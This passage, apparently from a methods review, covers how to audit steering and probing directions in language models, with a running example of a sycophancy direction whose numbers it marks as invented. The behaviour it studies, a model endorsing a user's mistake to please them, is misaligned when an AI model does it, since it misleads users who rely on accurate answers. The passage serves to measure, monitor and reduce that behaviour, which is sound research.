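The unadjusted p-value for each family of null directions is (k + 1)/321, where k is the number of null directions that do at least as well as the real one. The correction for testing three families multiplies the smallest p-value, 1/321, by three, which gives about .009, and leaves the largest, 5/321, at about .016. The threshold was .01, so the real direction passed against the first two families and failed against the third, the sign-randomised directions. Four of those did at least as well as the real direction, which would have passed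 if only two had.

Random directions also widened the gap, by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect. Someone who compared the real direction only with the unsteered model would have attributed that quarter to the concept too.

The audit also required the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects to beat the null directions, to catch vectors that help on average but make some answers worse. That effect was −1.5 and failed against all three families of null directions. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an effect must be for this test to detect it, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for the direction rather than evidence against it.

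### Why sign-randomised directions resemble the original

Randomly reversing the differences should remove the concept, because the reversed and unreversed differences cancel on average. But they never cancel exactly, and rescaling the result to the standard dose magnifies whatever is left.

Let dᵢ be the difference in activations for pair i, and let u be the original direction scaled to length 1. The part of each difference that lies along u is pᵢ = dᵢ · u. After random reversals, the average over n pairs has a component along u that varies around zero with a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The average has a total length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Its cosine similarity with u is the first quantity divided by the second, so √n cancels:

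standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Suppose every difference has length 5, with 3 units along u and 4 in directions that vary from pair to pair. With 100 pairs, a null direction typically has a component of 0.3 along u and a length of 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, these fall to 0.03 and 0.05. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs does not make the null directions less similar to the original direction.

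For the Qwen direction, A was .606 and the measured standard deviation was .577. Of the sign-randomised directions, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, while none of the random directions did. The four sign-randomised directions that outperformed the original had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close copies of the direction being tested.

The p-value of .01558 is still valid if the two members of each pair would be interchangeable without the concept. But some of the null directions contained much of the original, so a direction can miss the threshold and still be better than an unrelated one. Null directions with a similarity of about 0.30 to the original had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.90 had 97%. Many different vectors would therefore beat random ones, so beating them doesn't show that a direction is the right one. Luo and colleagues recommend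 publishing A and the distribution of cosine similarities, which requires no further runs of the model.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similar pattern in 109 steering settings across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null directions' effects in 96% of settings when the null directions were random vectors of equal length, 84% when they were random vectors matched by KL divergence, and 72% when they were sign-randomised vectors. The average effect was close to zero for all three kinds, but this is misleading for sign-randomised vectors because draws that resemble the original direction cancel out draws that resemble its reverse.

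### Positive controls and users who are right

A failed audit means little if no direction could have passed. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls with 512 items and 999 null directions per family. A direction for continuing English text in French passed every part of the audit in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for removing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. These passes are fragile, since none held in an analysis that allowed for slightly unfair coin tosses. The controls also used a more balanced way of reversing signs than the sycophancy audit did, so they show that a direction can pass the general design, but not how strict the original test was.

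Luo and colleagues ran a more informative check on sycophancy, writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. A direction that made the model disagree with every user would have the same effect.

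The training pairs may explain this. The preferred reply in every pair began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the direction may include a push towards "No". Even in the fourth combination, where the scores improved for both kinds of user, accuracy with mistaken users fell from 51 to 50 of the 64 facts.

DeepSeek did worse than Qwen in the scored tests but better in human ratings of written answers. In those ratings, the share of correct answers to mistaken users rose by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen, with no loss for correct users in either. Developers who care about written answers therefore need to test them too.

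### A concept or a bias towards one answer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows how a bias towards one word can look like improved reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct logic problems with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". The model almost always chose "entailment", so it did nearly perfectly on problems where that was correct, such as when A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and the inference is that A is taller than C. It never recognised a contradiction, such as the inference that someone married to Bob is married to herself.

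Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between problems the model got right and those it got wrong. Applying the vector only to contradiction problems raised accuracy to 100%. Their cross-rule transfer check applies the vector to problems that the model already solves and whose correct answer is the other label. In this check, the vector lowered accuracy on entailment problems from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500.

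Other results point to a bias towards one word. Steering only the token where the model gives its answer had the full effect, while steering the reasoning before it had none. Adding a constant to the model's score for the label matched steering exactly on three other benchmarks, though with only 100 problems each. The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. Its text states that no strength restored contradictions without harming entailment, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at three weaker settings.

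A vector computed from shuffled labels also turned every answer into "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the near-perfect overlap between being right and answering "entailment", but shuffling should break that link on average. Luo and colleagues' derivation suggests another explanation. If activations vary mostly along the line between the two answers, a difference vector computed from shuffled labels will often lie close to that line once rescaled. The vector could equally have pointed the opposite way, so a single shuffled vector is a poor control.

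For sycophancy, the equivalent of an entailment problem is a case where the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) adds an easy check for multiple-choice tests. Reversing the order of the options helps separate sycophancy from a tendency to answer "Agree".

### Frozen settings and limits on damage

A search over many layers and strengths can find a setting that works by luck, so the final test should use new data, with no further adjustment. When Wu and colleagues used one hand-picked setting, the share of concepts that passed their controls ranged from 25 to 88% across the five Qwen3 models. When they chose the setting on some concepts and tested it on others, the share ranged from 71 to 100%.

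For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour. Raj then chose the most effective intervention strength that kept losses on three capability benchmarks within a limit, which applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. Finally, Raj fixed these settings and tested them on new data.

| Allowed loss | Settings that steered at all, out of 56 | Settings that passed on new data |
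|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on behaviour was stable, averaging 0.125 during selection and 0.124 afterwards. At the 1-point limit, almost all failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may reflect small samples rather than real damage. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the net change is zero, but its 95% interval extends a point below zero.

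The limits also protected only the benchmarks they covered. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10 points on average, although most of the individual drops were not statistically significant with only 64 questions. In written answers, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering hallucination in either direction raised its average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, so the hallucination vector seems to have done general damage.

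### A positive result on medical notes

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report a success in 11 Qwen and Gemma models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that medical coders had assigned to 17 broad groups of diseases, called chapters. For each chapter, they averaged the difference in SAE latents between notes inside and outside it, and converted the result into a direction. They added the correct chapter's direction while the model picked a chapter from a lettered list, and used four controls:

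- directions found by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled chapter labels
- the direction for a wrong chapter
- random vectors of the same size
- the vector that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter

The correct direction raised the probability of the right letter by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen models and by at most 0.02 in the Gemma models. The letter's own vector did not reproduce the effect, which is good evidence against a simple bias towards one answer.

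The evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Gemma. In two of the six Gemma models, the confidence interval for the effect includes zero, and in two the correct direction did no better than random vectors. Subtracting the effect of random vectors can also make a direction look better than it is. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, steering raised the probability by only 0.0015, but random vectors lowered it by 0.032, so the chapter-specific effect comes out at 0.033, almost all of it due to the random vectors.

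From the seventh chapter on, the prompt also pairs chapter names with the wrong diagnostic codes. For instance, it lists circulatory disease under the codes for respiratory disease. This mismatch may have caused some of the models' errors, and steering may have helped partly by resolving it.

### Control tasks and permuted labels

Probes need baselines as much as interventions do. In a permuted-label test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the training examples and refits the probe. Its accuracy on the test set should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, information is probably leaking from the training set into the test set.

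The shuffled-label test is easy to pass because a probe can use any real difference between the groups, including a dataset artefact. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described, compared with 10.6% after the labels were shuffled. But a classifier that only counted words reached 54.6%, so at most nine points of the probe's accuracy require information beyond word counts. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) warns that shuffling shows that a result depends on the labels but doesn't rule out confounding.

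In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a probe has to memorise a fixed random tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for their linear probe and 4.5 for their small neural network. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left its accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

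This control can prevent false discoveries. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural-network probes for the colours of objects scored 82% and 88% in two Llama models, but control probes scored 88% and 96%. The researchers rejected the finding in all six models they tested. However, low selectivity does not always mean that a finding is false. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure, because word identity is easier to read from activations than structure is.

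A sycophancy probe labels whole replies rather than words, so the equivalent control would give each question a random label and use that label for every reply to the question. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them for new replies to the same questions, it is able to distinguish the questions, and a fair test must use questions that were not in the training data.

### A procedure in order of cost

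These audits and the earlier experiments suggest nine steps, starting with the ones that take the least effort. In the running example, a developer wants a direction for sycophantic agreement, and **all of the developer's numbers are invented**. The developer starts with the difference in mean activations between replies that endorse a user's mistake and replies that correct it. This direction has an AUROC of 0.96 on new examples of the same kind.

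**1. Listing and separating rival labels.** Sycophantic replies agree with the user, are false, and respond to a user who is mistaken. A direction could track any of these properties, so the developer compares sycophantic replies with three other kinds that each share exactly one of them.

| Sycophantic replies compared with | Shared property | First direction (invented AUROC) | Rebuilt direction (invented AUROC) |
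|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of a mistaken user | The user is wrong | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with a correct user | The reply agrees | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Contradictions of a correct user | The reply is false | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A direction that tracked only agreement would score 0.5 in the second row, and the first direction scores close to that. The developer rebuilds the direction by contrasting sycophantic replies with the average of the other three kinds. This rules out each listed rival as the whole explanation. The new direction could still track something unlisted, such as length, or the sum of the three properties. A direction that tracked the sum would rank sycophantic replies highest, but steering against it would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

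**2. Word-count baseline.** In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word-count classifiers detected sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. Similar classifiers reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). The comparison should include data unlike the training set, where word counts did significantly worse than the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In the second row of the table, the developer's baseline scores 0.72 and the direction scores 0.88. Vocabulary alone therefore cannot explain the result, though the direction may still rely on it in part. A permuted-label test adds almost no work at this point.

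**3. Hold out whole groups.** The test set should contain topics, question sources and writing models that do not occur in training. The resulting drop in performance varies widely. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept all notes from the same patient together, the AUROC in one model fell only from 0.881 to 0.877. Raj built sycophancy vectors on one subject and tested them on another. Among vectors with a clear effect on their own subject, the median kept 46.5% of that effect. The developer's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.81 on new topics. This test can detect memorised topics, but not an artefact that all the groups share.

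**4. The test data should resemble the data in the intended use.** The developer labels a sample of real conversations and finds that a threshold catching 80% of sycophantic replies also flags 4% of the others. If one reply in 200 is sycophantic, only about 9% of flagged replies are sycophantic. That may be accurate enough for choosing replies to review, but not for blocking them. The result holds only while the traffic and the model stay similar.

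**5. Freezing the probe.** The developer keeps the vector, layer and threshold fixed and applies them to replies written under a new system prompt. Refitting would mix changes in the model with changes in the probe, as Jayabahu's 15 prompts showed. A stable score shows that the direction keeps its meaning under the new prompt, but not that the model uses it.

**6. Gradient prediction.** One backward pass per prompt estimates how much a small step along the direction would change the model's preference for the sycophantic answer. In Luo and colleagues' audit, artificial directions with the same alignment to this gradient as the real one had effects of about 3.95, close to the real direction's 4.23. If the predicted effect is near zero, it may be worth trying another layer before running full experiments. The gradient predicts only the effect of small steps, and it doesn't show what the direction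 means. Some researchers also require a minimum detection score before they intervene. Aamir and Bin Adil use an AUROC of 0.70, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also sets a minimum. This can save work, but the direction with the highest AUROC is often not the best one for steering.

**7. Intervening with null directions and the reversed sign.** The developer scales all the vectors so that they produce the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, then measures how often the model gives in to a mistaken user with each one.

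| Steering (all numbers invented) | Model gives in |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Against the direction | 12% |
| Along the direction | 29% |
| 300 random directions | 18% on average, 14% at the lowest |
| 300 sign-randomised directions | below 12% for five, all with cosines above 0.8 |

The opposite effects of the two signs and the gap between this direction and random ones are good evidence that the effect depends on the direction. The five sign-randomised vectors that did better are near copies of the direction, so they are only weak evidence against this. With 100 null directions in each of three families, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 3/101, or about .03, so a threshold of .01 needs at least 300 per family. If the direction fails, the developer can check whether the test is sensitive enough by adding vectors with a known alignment to the gradient. If it passes, the test still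 doesn't show whether the direction represents sycophancy or opposition to users in general.

**8. Measure side effects.** The most important test is whether the steered model still agrees with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. At full strength, the developer's model accepts only 66% of valid corrections, down from 75%. At half strength, it accepts 73% and gives in to 15% of mistaken users, so the developer chooses half strength. Further tests should cover long written answers and capabilities not used to choose the strength, though no set of tests covers every ability that steering might harm.

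**9. Small-scale retraining compared with random removal.** To use the direction as a data filter, the developer removes the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and retrains. The model then gives in to 22% of mistaken users, compared with 30% without removal and 28 to 31% after five random removals of the same size. A filter that did nothing would have the lowest of the six results one time in six, so the size of the gap matters more than the ranking. As the OLMo 3 experiments showed, a failure here doesn't prove that the direction is bad, because the behaviour may not depend on any removable set of examples. A success in a small run may not carry over to full-scale training.

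### Which steps each use needs

| Use of the direction | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring conversations | 1–5 | The model need not use the direction, but the scores must be right on real traffic |
| Steering | 1, 3 and 5–8 | The effect and its side effects matter more than detection |
| Ablation | 1, 3 and 5–8, then a refitted probe | Other directions may carry the same concept |
| Tracing or removing training data | 1–5 and 9 | Only retraining shows whether the chosen examples caused the behaviour |
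| Penalising or removing a direction during training | 1–9, then a refitted probe | The model may learn the behaviour along another direction |

A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the activations after ablation. If it can still detect the concept, the ablation has not removed the concept. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating one direction does not test whether a model needs a concept.

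What to do next depends on which step the direction fails. A direction that fails in steps 1 to 4 usually needs different training examples. One that passes those steps but has no effect in step 7, even at other layers and higher doses, can still serve as a monitor. If the direction works in step 7 but makes the model treat correct users worse in step 8, the developer should return to step 1 and look for the rival label that the direction still contains.
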